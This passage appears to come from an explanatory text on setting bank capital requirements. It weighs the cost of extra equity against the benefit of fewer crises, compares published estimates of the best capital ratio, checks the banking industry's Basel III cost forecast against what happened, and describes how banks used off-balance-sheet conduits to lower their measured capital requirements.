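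Other evidence suggests that shareholders do accept a lower return when banks have more capital. Miles, Yang and Marcheggiano (2011), in *Optimal bank capital*, find that doubling the capital of British banks would raise their average funding cost by only about 10 to 40 basis points. They compared the betas of large British banks with the banks' leverage every six months from 1997 to 2010. When assets are 30 times capital, the results imply a required return on equity of 14.85% and an average funding cost of 5.33%. Doubling capital, which halves leverage to 15, lowers the required return to 12.6% and raises the funding cost to 5.51%. If shareholders still required 14.85%, the funding cost would rise to 5.66%. The increase is therefore 18 basis points instead of 33, so the lower required return cancels about 45% of it.

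That 45% is the lowest of their three estimates of the Modigliani–Miller offset. A different form of the same equation gives about 75%. A third method, which uses earnings relative to share prices instead of beta, gives about 100%, though the data are noisy. The first two methods assume that a lower beta brings a proportionally lower required return. Baker and Wurgler agree that capital makes bank shares safer, but they dispute that investors accept a proportionally lower return as a result.

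Historical data on loan rates support the lower estimates of the cost of higher capital requirements. Between 1880 and 1960 British banks had about half the leverage of recent decades, yet Miles and colleagues find no sign that they charged more for loans. A 1931 official report put the usual loan rate at half a percentage point to one point above the Bank of England's rate. Since 2000 the average margin has been close to two points. In the United States, margins on business loans rose slightly as banks took on more debt. Borrowers and the length of loans also changed over those years, so the comparison can rule out a very large effect of capital on loan rates but not a small one.

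More recent research also suggests a sizeable offset. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) cites studies suggesting that the offset may be larger than the Bank assumed in 2015, though it stresses the uncertainty. A regulator can reasonably assume that extra equity makes loans somewhat more expensive, but by less than the calculation with a fixed return on equity implies.

### The regulator's sum

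To turn these costs into a requirement, a regulator can set them against the benefit of avoiding crises:

Yearly net gain = (fall in the yearly probability of a crisis × cost of a crisis) − yearly output lost because credit is dearer

The last term is smaller than the change in bank funding costs might suggest, because companies also raise money elsewhere. Miles and colleagues estimate the effect of doubling the banking system's capital. If banks pass on the full 18 basis points, and British firms get a third of their finance from banks, firms' overall cost of finance rises by 6 basis points. On a starting cost of 10%, that is a proportional increase of 0.6%. Firms then invest less, and output ends up permanently lower by about 0.15%.

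The Basel Committee's *An assessment of the long-term economic impact of stronger capital and liquidity* (2010), written during the preparation of Basel III, weighed the costs of higher requirements against the benefits. Historically, a country has had a banking crisis every 20 to 25 years on average, a yearly probability of 4% to 5%. Estimates of the total output lost in a crisis range from 20% of one year's output to well over 100%, with a median of about 60%. Among estimates that assume output eventually returns to its old path, the median is about 20%. Lowering the yearly probability by one percentage point therefore saves an expected 0.6% of output a year if a crisis loses 60%, and 0.2% if it loses 20%.

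The Committee found that an extra percentage point of capital would raise loan rates by 13 basis points and reduce output by 0.09%. Meeting the new liquidity standard would reduce output by another 0.08%, counted once and not for each point of capital. If a crisis costs 60% of output, an extra point of capital is worth its cost if it lowers the yearly probability of a crisis by at least 0.15 percentage points. If a crisis costs 20%, it has to lower the probability by at least 0.45 percentage points.

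The effect of an extra percentage point of capital depends on how much capital banks already have. In the Committee's models, moving from 7% to 8% reduces the probability of a crisis three times as much as moving from 10% to 11%. The table below applies that pattern, assuming that the move from 7% to 8% lowers the probability by 1.2 percentage points.

| Capital ratio | Fall in yearly crisis probability (points) | Gain if a crisis costs 60% (% of output) | Gain if a crisis costs 20% (% of output) | Output lost (%) |
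|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% to 8% | 1.20 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 8% to 9% | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| 9% to 10% | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 10% to 11% | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 11% to 12% | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 12% to 13% | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 13% to 14% | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

*The 1.2 is an illustration. The Committee's figures supply the pattern of decline, the crisis costs and the output lost.*

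With a crisis cost of 60%, each increase in the capital ratio is worthwhile up to 13%, but with a cost of 20% the regulator should stop at 10%. A regulator who doesn't know which cost is right can compare the two possible mistakes. Choosing 13% when 10% was enough wastes about 0.1% of output a year, while choosing 10% when 13% was right forgoes about 0.25%. Erring on the high side is safer in this example because unneeded capital has a steady, modest cost, while the benefit lost with each missing point grows as the ratio falls further below the right level.

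Several of the Committee's assumptions overstate the cost. It assumed that banks would recover every expense from borrowers and that shareholders would keep demanding a return of nearly 15%, however safe the bank became. Admati and colleagues criticize such assumptions, which the Institute of International Finance, a bank lobby group, also used to forecast the effects of higher requirements. If the return on equity were 10%, loan rates would rise by 7 basis points for each additional percentage point of capital, instead of 13. Banks could also avoid raising rates by cutting operating expenses by 4%.

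The Committee's estimate of the benefits could be too low or too high. It counted no benefit from making crises milder, and it drew its crisis costs from episodes in which governments had spent heavily to limit the damage. Both choices could make the estimate too low, but the Committee also acknowledged that the research might overestimate what crises cost. The least certain part is the link between capital and the probability of a crisis, which the Committee estimated partly from past crises and partly by simulating losses across a banking system. It called this link very hard to estimate precisely, and said that readers should not take the study as support for any particular capital ratio.

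### Why estimates of the best ratio differ

Because few banking crises are on record, Miles and colleagues used almost 200 years of economic history, with about 4,500 yearly changes in output per person across 31 countries. They assumed that risk-weighted assets lose value in the same proportion as output, and that a crisis occurs when the loss is as large as the banks' equity. Under those assumptions, banks with capital equal to 10% of risk-weighted assets would have failed in 2.5% of the years in the data, and banks with 15% in 1.2%. Output has fallen by 15% or more about once in 80 years, whereas under a normal distribution it would happen once in 600.

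"Optimal Bank Capital" assumes that a crisis lowers output by 10%, with three quarters of that loss lasting five years and the rest permanent. The total loss is about 140% of a year's output. On these assumptions, raising capital from 10% to 15% of risk-weighted assets is worth about 1.8% of output a year and costs about 0.2%. The paper's best estimates for the ratio lie between 16% and 20%. These estimates exclude the most extreme disasters in the data, mostly connected with wars and political upheaval. When the paper includes a small chance of a 35% fall in output and assumes that capital is cheap, the best ratio rises to 47%.

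The same approach also gives high ratios for the euro area. *Optimal capital ratios for banks in the euro area* largely follows it, and the Bank of England's 2025 review of research lists a euro-area range of 16% to 31%. The review covered more than 70 studies published since the Bank's 2015 assessment, 14 of which estimated a best ratio. The Bank converted the results to approximate CET1 ratios to make them comparable.

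The review includes work by the Federal Reserve economists Firestone, Lorenc and Ranish; a book by Cline, an economist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics; and the Minneapolis Plan, a proposal by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis to end bailouts of large banks. The table lists these results alongside those of Miles and colleagues, whose measure of capital is close to CET1.

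| Estimate | Best CET1 ratio | Treatment of crises |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of England, 2025 benchmark before adjusting for mismeasured risk | 9.5% | Assumes regulators can handle failing banks in an orderly way |
| Bank of England staff, 2015 | 8.5–12.5% | Same |
| Cline, US, Japan and EU | 12–14% | Allows for reforms made after 2008 |
| Firestone, Lorenc and Ranish, US | 11.5–24.5% | Allows for reforms, with a wide range of crisis costs |
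| Miles and colleagues, UK | 16–20% | Includes rare and severe falls in output; no allowance for reforms |
| Minneapolis Plan, US | 22% | High crisis costs; no allowance for reforms |

All these figures are above Basel III's 7%, although the largest banks must also meet the G-SIB surcharge and many countries add their own requirements.

Estimates of the best capital ratio differ partly because researchers disagree about the cost of equity. In the example based on the Basel Committee's figures, halving the cost of capital would raise the best ratio from 13% to 15%. If Admati and colleagues are right that the social cost is close to zero, even a tiny reduction in the risk of a crisis would justify another percentage point of capital, so the calculation sets hardly any upper limit. Admati and Hellwig have proposed equity of 20% to 30% of total assets, without risk weights. Money and Banking's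 *Setting Bank Capital Requirements* (2020) suggests starting at 10% to 15% of total assets, including off-balance-sheet exposures. For a bank whose assets have an average risk weight of 60%, that equals about 17% to 25% of risk-weighted assets.

Yet studies that treat equity as expensive can still produce high ratios. The Bank of England puts five studies in that group, with results from 9% to 60%. The highest, 25% to 60%, is for Sweden, where banks are large relative to the economy and a crisis would therefore cost more. The lower results in the Bank's review come mainly from models of the whole economy in which shocks follow a normal distribution and crises do limited damage. The Bank doubts that such models are well suited to rare disasters.

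Cline varies several assumptions at once to see how far the answer moves.

| Assumption | Value favoring a low ratio | Central value | Value favoring a high ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost of a crisis, as a share of yearly output | 30% | 64% | 100% |
| Cost of equity to banks | 13% | 10% | 7% |
| Modigliani–Miller offset | 35% | 45% | 60% |
| Share of the rise in bank loan rates that spreads to other lenders | 70% | 50% | 20% |

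The offset in the third row has a large effect by itself. Raising it from 35% to 60% cuts the share of the apparent cost of equity that the economy bears from 65% to 40%. Economists know less about the last row, which covers how other lenders respond when banks charge more. If they raise their rates too, credit becomes more expensive across the economy. If they keep their rates low, output falls less, but some lending moves to firms outside the capital rules.

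### How the Bank of England chose its number

The Bank of England has published the parts of its calculation, so readers can see where it relied on judgment. In 2015 its staff estimated that Tier 1 capital of 10% to 14% of risk-weighted assets would be best for long-run growth if risk weights were accurate. The Bank chose 11% and then added capital for risks that the weights missed. In December 2025 it lowered the total by one percentage point.

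| Tier 1 capital, % of risk-weighted assets | 2015 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying best level | 11 | 11 |
| Countercyclical buffer in normal conditions | 0.5 | Included above |
| Addition for mismeasured risk | 2.5 | 2 |
| Benchmark | 14 | 13 |

The largest judgment behind the Bank's 11% concerns resolution regimes, the legal procedures governments created after the financial crisis for taking over a failing bank, imposing losses on its investors and keeping its essential services running. The Bank decided that a credible regime would make crises rarer and less damaging, so it lowered its estimate of the capital needed by about 5 percentage points, or £95 billion. Without that reduction, the estimate would be about 16%. The reduction accounts for much of the gap between the Bank's estimate and that of Miles and colleagues.

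The evidence for those 5 points is thin. The Bank cites its own assessments of the large British banks' plans and the successful resolution of Silicon Valley Bank UK in 2023, but that bank was small, and Britain has not yet put a major one through the procedure. Large British banks must also generally have enough capital and debt that can absorb losses in resolution to equal, together, twice their minimum capital requirement. Cutting the minimum can therefore weaken the resolution regime, which was supposed to make the cut safe.

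The Bank lowered its benchmark even though its new evidence on costs didn't support a reduction. It found that the gap between the cost of equity and the cost of debt had probably narrowed since 2015, when it assumed a gap of about 10 points, and a narrower gap makes extra capital cheaper. It also saw greater risks in the world economy, although British households and companies had less debt. The Bank justified the reduction on the grounds that some banks had become less important to the system and that new rules would measure risk better.

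Banks' average risk weights have fallen by 7.5 percentage points since the start of 2016, so even the old 14% benchmark required about £60 billion less capital than it would have with the earlier weights. The Bank of England acknowledges that the new 13% benchmark is toward the low end of its own range and of published estimates, and it warns that going much lower could reduce growth significantly. It calculates that current requirements are worth about £15 billion a year to the British economy, or over £500 per household, compared with those before the financial crisis.

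### Does more capital prevent crises?

Almost all of the benefit in these calculations comes from preventing crises, but the historical evidence that capital prevents them is weaker than one might expect. Òscar Jordà, Björn Richter, Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor assembled bank balance sheets for 17 advanced economies from 1870 onward and found that banking systems with higher capital ratios were no less likely to have a crisis. In their VoxEU summary, *What has bank capital ever done for us?*, they report that rapid credit growth was by far the best single warning sign. Heavy lending relative to deposits and reliance on borrowing from financial markets also preceded crises, but they added little predictive power beyond credit growth.

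Raising a requirement might still prevent crises despite this result. Banks with riskier loans may need more capital to satisfy investors or regulators, so a high ratio can be a sign of danger as well as a protection against it. The historical ratios also compare capital with total assets, without adjusting for how risky those assets were. Admati and colleagues cite research in which individual banks with more capital were more likely to survive a crisis. Capital may protect a bank from a given loss but do little to stop the lending boom that causes the loss.

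The finding is still a problem for the calculations. Miles and colleagues define a crisis as a loss that uses up the banks' equity, so in their calculation more capital prevents crises by definition. The Basel Committee relied partly on statistical estimates that did link more capital to fewer crises, but those estimates covered fewer countries and a shorter period than the later research.

Jordà and colleagues found a clearer benefit after a crisis had begun. Economies whose banks had entered it with more capital recovered much faster. Banks that still have equity after heavy losses are under less pressure to cut lending. The Basel Committee had found some evidence of such an effect in 2010, but it had data on only ten crises and left the effect out.

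A faster recovery could justify a substantial capital requirement by itself. Suppose that capital has no effect on the yearly probability of a crisis, which stays at 4.5%, and that a crisis costs 60% of a year's output. An extra point of capital that reduced this cost to 58% would save an average of 0.09% of output a year, as much as the Committee estimated the extra point would cost. A larger reduction would produce a net gain. A regulator who accepts this reasoning would need another tool to prevent crises, such as limits on rapid credit growth, because capital would mainly affect how much damage crises do.

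## Checking the industry's estimate of the cost

Regulators who weigh the benefits of bank capital against its cost need an estimate of that cost, and the banks that must comply often supply one first. In June 2010, while the Basel Committee was still working on Basel III, the Institute of International Finance (IIF), the bank lobby group, forecast the effects of the planned reforms. According to TradeArabia's *Reforms will cost 10m jobs warn banks* (2010), it expected them to take 0.6 percentage points a year off growth in the United States, the euro area and Japan from 2011 to 2015. It also expected output to end up about 3% lower than without the reforms, with almost 10 million fewer jobs. One large French bank warned that Europe faced two years of certain recession or four years of zero growth.

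Official forecasters expected a far smaller loss than the IIF did. Banks then raised their capital by much more than the forecasters had assumed, and the jump in loan rates that the IIF predicted did not happen. But some of the banks that came under pressure cut their lending sharply, so the official forecasts were not entirely right either.

### Three forecasts of the same reform

In February 2010, the chairs of the Basel Committee and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, set up the Macroeconomic Assessment Group (MAG). Its members were modeling experts from central banks and regulators in 15 countries and from several international institutions. The MAG's *Assessing the macroeconomic impact of the transition to stronger capital and liquidity* (2010) estimated that the loss of output would peak at 0.22% almost nine years after banks began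 to adjust, then partly reverse. Slovik and Cournède's OECD paper *Macroeconomic impact of Basel III* (2011) forecast that annual growth would be 0.05 to 0.15 percentage points lower.

In September 2011 the IIF revised its forecast to a loss of 3.2% of output over five years and 7.5 million jobs, HousingWire reported. The output figure hardly changed, but the similarity doesn't confirm the old forecast because the new one also covered Britain and Switzerland. The forecast job losses fell by about a quarter despite the added countries.

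*Estimating the Costs of Financial Regulation* (Elliott and Santos, 2012), a draft for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), compares the forecasts. The table below uses its figures for the IIF and the OECD. The MAG figure for loan rates is the MAG's estimate for one percentage point of capital, multiplied by the 1.3 points it thought banks needed. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point.

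| Forecast | Rise in loan rates (basis points) | Output lost | Output lost per 100 basis points |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIF, 2011 to 2015 | 362 | 3% | 0.8% |
| OECD, after five years | 51 | 0.75% | 1.5% |
| MAG, at the worst point | 20 | 0.22% | 1.1% |

The three forecasters expected broadly similar damage from a given rise in loan rates, and the IIF expected the least. The IIF's total is much larger because it expected loan rates to rise seven times as much as the OECD expected and 18 times as much as the MAG expected. In the United States, it expected credit to cost an average of almost five percentage points more for five years.

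Elliott and Santos thought the IIF had also exaggerated the effect of higher loan rates on output and jobs. They wrote that OECD economists had put the IIF's assumptions about banks into a different model of the economy and got a loss of 0.75% instead of 3%. But in Elliott and Santos's own table, the OECD's rise in loan rates is a seventh of the IIF's, so the two forecasts already differed on loan rates, before any estimate of the effect on the wider economy.

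### From required capital to loan rates

The simplest way to estimate the rise in loan rates is to assume that the bank passes on the whole extra cost of equity to its borrowers:

Rise in loan rates = extra equity × (return owners demand − interest rate on debt) ÷ loans

The example bank from the section on ratios has 80 of loans, 60 of risk-weighted assets and 8 of equity. To raise its capital ratio by one percentage point, it must replace 0.6 of debt with equity. If owners demand a 13% return and lenders 3%, this costs the bank 0.06 a year, and it must charge 0.075 percentage points (7.5 basis points) more on its loans to cover it. Most researchers have estimated that each percentage point of capital raises loan rates by between 2 and 20 basis points in the long run. The MAG's median estimate was 15.5 basis points.

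A rise of 362 basis points, the IIF's figure, would bring the example bank an extra 2.9 a year. At the same returns, the formula gives that increase only if the bank replaces 29 of debt with equity, so that equity funds 37% of its assets. If the bank instead raised its capital ratio by a more plausible four points, its owners would have to demand a return of 39% rather than 13% to produce the same rise. The IIF also counted other reforms, including liquidity rules and bank taxes, so capital need not explain the whole rise. Even so, something in the forecast seems to have been far from normal experience.

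Part of the answer is the return the IIF expected investors to demand. Elliott and Santos report that in the IIF's main scenario, this return depended heavily on how many securities banks were selling. The IIF expected banks to sell a great many, including both long-term debt and shares. Euromoney's *Financial reform will hold back economic growth until 2016* gives the IIF's projection of $1.5 trillion in net long-term debt funding by 2020. Investors may well want a higher return when every bank is selling at once. But a safer bank should also be able to offer them a lower return, as the dispute over the cost of equity showed, and the IIF allowed less for this than most analysts did.

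The size of the shortfall matters as much as the return. To calculate it, a forecaster has to estimate how much capital banks would have had without the rule, which nobody can observe. Suppose a bank had a ratio of 5% before the crisis, investors now insist on 8%, and the new rule requires 10%. The rule is responsible for only two of the five points. Elliott and Santos argue that the IIF measured from close to the pre-crisis level, and so included the cost of an increase that rating agencies and frightened investors would have forced on banks anyway. They started instead from banks' actual capital at the end of 2010. They admit that this could understate the shortfall, because some banks had already begun to prepare for Basel III by then.

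The MAG chose a small capital shortfall of 1.3 percentage points, the difference between the 7% ratio that Basel III would require and the 5.7% that large international banks averaged at the end of 2009 under the new definitions. This left out the surcharge on the largest banks, which regulators had not yet settled, and any capital that banks might choose to keep above the requirement. The MAG warned that each extra percentage point would lower output by another 0.17%. When it added the surcharge in October 2011, its estimate rose to a 0.34% loss of output and a 31-basis-point increase in loan rates, according to the BIS's *Assessment of the macroeconomic impact*.

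Lastly, a forecaster must decide what a bank can do besides charge more for loans. It can cut its expenses, accept lower profits, pay depositors a little less or attach stricter conditions to its loans. The final version of Elliott and Santos's paper, *Assessing the Cost of Financial Regulation* (2012), allows for lower expenses and lower returns to investors. It estimates that loan rates would rise in the long run by 28 basis points in the United States, 18 in Europe and 8 in Japan, even though it covers derivatives rules, taxes and fees as well as Basel III. According to Institutional Investor, they concluded that banks could adapt "without actions that would harm the wider economy".

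### From loan rates to output

When loans cost more, companies and households borrow and spend less. The size of this effect depends on how quickly loan costs rise and whether central banks respond.

The MAG compared three speeds for raising capital by the same 1.3 points.

| Time taken to raise the capital | Largest loss of output | When the loss peaks | Slowdown in yearly growth until then |
|---|---|---|---|
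| 8 years | 0.22% | After 35 quarters | 0.03 points |
| 4 years | 0.25% | After 18 quarters | 0.05 points |
| 2 years | 0.29% | After 10 quarters | 0.11 points |

If banks meet capital requirements quickly rather than slowly, the loss of output at its peak is only a third larger, but growth slows almost four times as much during the transition. A forecaster who reports only yearly growth over a short period will therefore make the same rule look much more expensive.

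Loan rates can rise much more at first if banks have to raise capital quickly. Roger and Vlček, economists at the IMF, calculated in 2011 that if banks had two years to raise their capital ratios by two percentage points, loan spreads would rise by 120 basis points at first but by only 15 in the long run. The IIF looked mainly at the first few years and Elliott and Santos at the long run, which explains part of the gap between their estimates. The short-run cost still matters, because a recovery nine years later doesn't compensate people who lose their jobs in a slowdown. But that cost comes from the timetable, so a regulator can reduce it by giving banks more time.

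In 2010 the IIF forecast that growth would be lower by 0.6 points a year for five years and by an average of 0.3 points a year over ten. Both add up to a 3% loss of output, so the loss would stop growing after 2015 but would not shrink. In the MAG's forecast, the loss shrinks from 0.22% to 0.13% by the twelfth year.

Central banks can offset part of the loss by cutting interest rates. In the MAG's models where capital requirements affected output only through loan rates, an extra percentage point of capital reduced output by 0.18% if the central bank did nothing and by 0.11% if it responded. In models where banks also became choosier about borrowers, the figures were 0.21% and 0.14%. The OECD economists assumed no response, and calculated that lowering policy rates by 30 to 80 basis points could cancel the whole effect. Their assumption was fair for the first years, because rates in many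 countries were already close to zero in 2010. But assuming no response can't explain the IIF's forecast, which was about 14 times the MAG's, because taking the response out of the MAG's models raises the loss by only a half to two thirds.

The MAG's estimates also varied a good deal around their small median. It collected results from 97 models, and three fifths of them gave a loss of between 0.07% and 0.30% for each point of capital, but several gave more than 0.50%. Later researchers did not narrow the range much. *Macroeconomic Impact of Basel III: Evidence from a Meta-Analysis* (2017) pooled more than 312 estimates from 48 studies and found a negative but moderate average effect, with results that varied widely.

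The MAG's forecast covers only the cost of moving to the new requirements, not the benefit of fewer crises. In 2011 the MAG put that benefit at up to 2.5% of output a year for Basel III and the surcharge together. *Assessing the Impact of Basel III* (de Bandt, Durdu and colleagues, 2024), a review of policymakers' models, also finds a long-run gain, though the result again depends on the assumed probability and severity of crises.

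### What happened to capital, loan rates and credit

In a VoxEU article four years after the forecasts, the economist Stephen Cecchetti compared them with what had happened. He had chaired the MAG, as the article discloses, so he was judging his own group's work against its rival's.

Between the end of 2009 and the end of 2013, the average capital ratio of the 102 largest banks rose from 5.7% to 10.2%. This 4.5-point rise was more than three times what the MAG had assumed, and it happened in half the time. The MAG had estimated that a four-year adjustment would reduce output by 0.19% for each point, which implies a loss of nearly 0.9% for the actual rise, instead of the 0.22% it forecast. The IIF was right that banks would need to add a great deal of capital, but they built it up more easily than the IIF had feared, because two thirds of the increase came from retained profits and only a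 third from selling shares.

Cecchetti found that lending spreads outside the euro area had "barely moved" and the volume of loans had grown. In 15 large economies, banks' interest margins in 2013 were more than 30 basis points below their 2000 to 2007 average, and their return on assets was about 40 basis points lower. Operating costs had fallen by about 75 basis points. Banks seem to have absorbed the higher capital requirements by spending less and earning less, two responses that the IIF had played down.

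In the euro area, by contrast, loan spreads generally rose and lending fell. Cecchetti blames the way supervisors ran their stress tests. In 2009, American supervisors had required banks that fell short to raise additional capital. European supervisors let banks meet a ratio by getting rid of assets, and euro area banks as a group did so. Money and Banking's *Higher capital requirements didn't slow the economy* adds that in countries where banks had more capital in 2006, credit tended to grow more relative to the economy over the next seven years, with a correlation of 0.47. This is only suggestive, because countries with weak banks had many other troubles in those years.

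These comparisons are strong enough to reject the IIF's forecast. A rise of almost five percentage points in the price of American credit would be hard to miss, and central banks could not have offset it by cutting their rates, which were already near zero. But the comparisons can't show whether the MAG was right. In its models, each extra percentage point of capital reduces lending by 1.4% from where it would otherwise be, so the 4.5 points that banks added would reduce it by about 6%. Lending worldwide grew by an average of 3.9% a year in the years to 2019, so credit could have kept growing even if the capital rules had removed a year and a half of that growth.

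### Why low interest rates cloud the result

Low interest rates reduce bank margins with or without a capital rule. Suppose banks lend at two points above the central bank's rate and pay depositors half the central bank's rate. When that rate is 4%, loans earn 6% and deposits cost 2%, so the margin is four points. When it is zero, loans earn 2% and deposits cost nothing, so the margin is two points. If capital requirements added 0.2 points to loan rates, a two-point fall in the margin would hide the increase. The fall in margins that Cecchetti reports is therefore weak evidence that capital was cheap. Loan spreads over the central bank's rate are better evidence because, in this example, they stay at two points when the rate falls.

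Easy monetary policy may also have made it easier for banks to adjust to the higher requirements. Low interest rates encourage people to borrow and help existing borrowers keep up their payments, which protects the profits that supplied most of the banks' new capital. Cecchetti accepts that easy monetary policy may have offset some of the harm and calls for a proper statistical analysis.

The Basel Committee's 2022 evaluation is a partial check on the industry's estimate, but most of its data run from 2011 to 2019, and the Committee acknowledges that interest rates were low in most countries throughout that period. Nobody has yet run the same test on a large increase in requirements made while central banks were raising rates.

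### Comparing affected banks with others

The Committee tried to separate the effects of the reforms from general trends by comparing banks with each other. If capital requirements reduce lending, banks that were further from meeting them should have cut lending more. The Committee followed almost 200 banks and used each bank's capital ratio when its country proposed the new rules to measure how far it was from meeting them.

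On this measure, weaker banks did not lend significantly less than the others. But when the Committee moved the starting point back toward the date when it had announced the standards, banks with lower capital ratios had significantly slower loan growth. The Committee's explanation is that many banks had begun to adjust before their own governments acted, so the first test missed part of the effect. That is plausible, and it makes the second result hard to dismiss. The evaluation's summary cautiously reports "only some indication" of slower loan growth at weaker banks, a finding that depends on the choice of date.

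The liquidity rule also seems to have reduced lending slightly. A bank whose liquidity coverage ratio started ten percentage points lower had lent 0.4% less than its peers two years later, though the result was only weakly significant. The Committee lacked adequate data on interest rates or collateral, so it could not tell whether banks had made loans more expensive or harder to get.

The Committee did find that funding became cheaper for the banks that had to change most. For each point by which a bank's leverage ratio was lower at the start, its cost of equity fell by 0.35 points more over five years. This doesn't settle whether extra equity is expensive, because the Committee's figures come from a standard formula that assumes investors accept lower returns on less volatile bank shares, which Baker and Wurgler dispute.

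Other economists have looked for cases in which requirements differed between banks for reasons unrelated to their customers. Fraisse, Lé and Thesmar (2020), in *The Real Effects of Bank Capital Requirements*, found one in France. Under Basel II, large French banks used their own models, so two banks lending to the same company could face different requirements on their loans to it. Comparing the two loans controls for the company's own demand for credit. They found that when the requirement was one percentage point higher, the bank lent between 2.3% and 4.5% less. That is two or three times the MAG's median for lending as a whole.

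*Banks Response to Higher Capital Requirements* (Gropp, Mosk and colleagues, 2019) studies the European capital exercise of 2011. In October of that year, the European Banking Authority told a group of large banks to reach a capital ratio of 9% by the following June. It selected banks in each country in order of size, starting with the largest, until the group covered at least half of the national banking system. A bank could therefore be included in one country while a bank of the same size in another was left out, so the researchers could compare similar banks. The included banks raised their ratios mainly by reducing their risk-weighted assets, not by adding equity. They lent less to companies and households, and companies that depended on them invested less and grew more slowly.

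Banks had only eight months, during a debt crisis when new shares were hard to sell. The exercise is good evidence of what happens when supervisors set a ratio with a short deadline and let banks choose how to meet it, but weak evidence about a requirement that banks can meet from their profits over eight years.

### How the total can hold steady while some banks cut sharply

Lending can fall sharply at particular banks with little effect on the whole economy, because customers can borrow elsewhere. If a new rule forces banks with 30% of total lending to cut back by 10%, total lending falls by 3%, or by less if other lenders take on some of their customers.

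| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected banks | 30 | 27 | −10% |
| Other banks | 70 | 72.1 | +3% |
| Total | 100 | 99.1 | −0.9% |

Here the other banks pick up 2.1 of the 3 that customers lost. Comparing the two groups gives a gap of 13 percentage points, while national figures show a fall of less than 1%. Both figures are correct, but multiplying the 13-point gap by the size of the banking system would greatly exaggerate the loss. The small national fall also doesn't prove that nobody was hurt, because some borrowers lost 0.9 of credit and could not replace it.

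Those borrowers are likely to be small firms, which often depend on one bank that knows them. Large companies can turn to another bank or sell bonds. Some loans also move to lenders outside the banking rules, which maintains total credit but may leave the risk in place.

Other banks can replace the lost lending only if they have spare capital and are willing to use it. When a rule binds on most banks in a country at once, or when the banks with spare capital are also afraid to lend, customers cannot borrow elsewhere and national lending falls too. This is one reason the euro area fared worse than the United States. A requirement that cost little in a country with healthy banks and a long phase-in could therefore be expensive in another.

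### Questions to put to an industry estimate

The IIF's forecast was not useless. It made its authors' assumptions open to challenge, and it drew attention to the danger of moving too fast. A regulator who receives such a figure, from banks or from any other industry facing a required safety margin, could ask:

- What would firms have done without the rule, now that their customers and investors know about the danger?
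- Which rules does the figure include, and how much of it belongs to the one under discussion?
- How large a change does it assume, and what would the cost be for each unit of change?
- Would the rise in prices be believable for a single typical firm, using that firm's own accounts?
- What could firms do besides raising prices, and has the forecaster allowed for it?
- How much of the loss is temporary, and how much would a longer phase-in save?
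- Which customers have no other supplier, and what would happen to them?
- What result, and by what date, would show that the forecast was wrong?

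## Preventing compliance on paper

A bank can meet a capital ratio by adding equity, taking less risk, or changing how the risk is measured. Regulatory arbitrage means lowering the measured requirement without lowering the risk by as much. It is usually legal, and it defeats the purpose of choosing the right ratio. If a bank understates its risk-weighted assets by a fifth, a 10% requirement gives only the protection of an 8% one.

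Banks have complied with capital requirements on paper by moving assets to companies outside their balance sheets, estimating their own risks favorably, and reducing their assets on the day supervisors take the figures. They also pay investors to take the first losses on their loans, which may or may not remove the risk.

### Moving assets off the balance sheet

Before the financial crisis, many large banks sponsored companies called conduits. A conduit bought loans and securities that came due in three to five years, and paid for them by selling commercial paper, which is debt that it had to repay within about a month. Money market funds bought the paper because the sponsoring bank promised to repay them if the conduit could not. By July 2007 conduits owed $1.3 trillion on this paper, according to *Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013).

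The capital rules treated credit guarantees and liquidity guarantees differently. A credit guarantee required the bank to repay investors whatever happened to the conduit's assets, so the bank needed as much capital as if it owned them. A liquidity guarantee required it to pay only while the assets were not in default. Regulators regarded this as a short-term credit line, and Basel I required no capital for lines of up to a year.

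Banks then defined default so that it would come too late to reduce their risk much. Typically, an asset was in default once a rating agency had downgraded it below investment grade, or once late payments had passed a set level. Both took time, and half of the outstanding paper came due within 28 days, so investors who saw trouble coming could collect their money while the guarantee was still in force. The bank therefore carried almost the same risk under either guarantee.

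| How the bank backs 100 of company loans | Risk-weighted assets | Capital needed at 8% | Bank's loss if the loans lose 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns them | 100 | 8 | 5 |
| Conduit with a credit guarantee | 100 | 8 | 5 |
| Conduit with a liquidity guarantee, US before 2004 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| The same, US from 2004 | 10 | 0.8 | 5 |
| The same, Basel II standard method | 20 | 1.6 | 5 |

American banks also had to meet a leverage test, which compared capital with total assets. After the energy company Enron hid debts in similar vehicles, US accounting rules required banks to put conduits back on their balance sheets. A bank could avoid this by selling the conduit's expected losses to an outside investor. The assets had high ratings, so their expected losses were tiny, and the notes sold for this purpose came to about 0.1% of conduit assets. A bank could remove $10 billion from its balance sheet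 by selling $10 million of notes, and still bear almost all of any serious loss. Citigroup restructured conduits with $93 billion of paper, slightly more than its Tier 1 capital, and kept less than $1 billion of their assets on its books.

The timing suggests that capital rules were a large part of banks' motive for sponsoring conduits. Conduits stopped growing in late 2001, when the accounting review began, and started growing again after regulators confirmed the low capital charge in 2004. Spain and Portugal required the same capital for assets in conduits as for assets on the balance sheet, and their banks sponsored no conduits.

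The comparison between banks is more convincing, because two countries can differ from the rest in many ways. Acharya and colleagues followed 126 large American and European banks from 2000 to 2006. When a bank's equity fell by 2.6 percentage points relative to its total assets, its conduits with liquidity guarantees tended to grow by about 10% of its equity. They found no such pattern for credit guarantees, which saved no capital. The link with the risk-weighted ratio was weak, as expected if banks were using conduits to keep that ratio steady.

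In August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas froze three funds that held mortgage securities, and investors stopped renewing conduit paper. By December the amount outstanding had fallen by more than a third. Only 2.5% of the paper defaulted, and investors with liquidity guarantees got all their money back, so the banks bore the losses. Acharya and colleagues estimate these losses at $68 billion to $204 billion, assuming the assets lost 5% to 15% of their value.

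Regulators responded by counting these commitments. The Basel III leverage ratio includes commitments outside the balance sheet, and under the liquidity coverage ratio, banks must assume that a conduit will draw its whole credit line within 30 days. Since 2010, American accounting rules have also made it much harder to keep conduits off the books. But American banks were already subject to a leverage test when they built their conduits, and it failed because they could choose which assets counted.

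### Choosing favorable risk estimates

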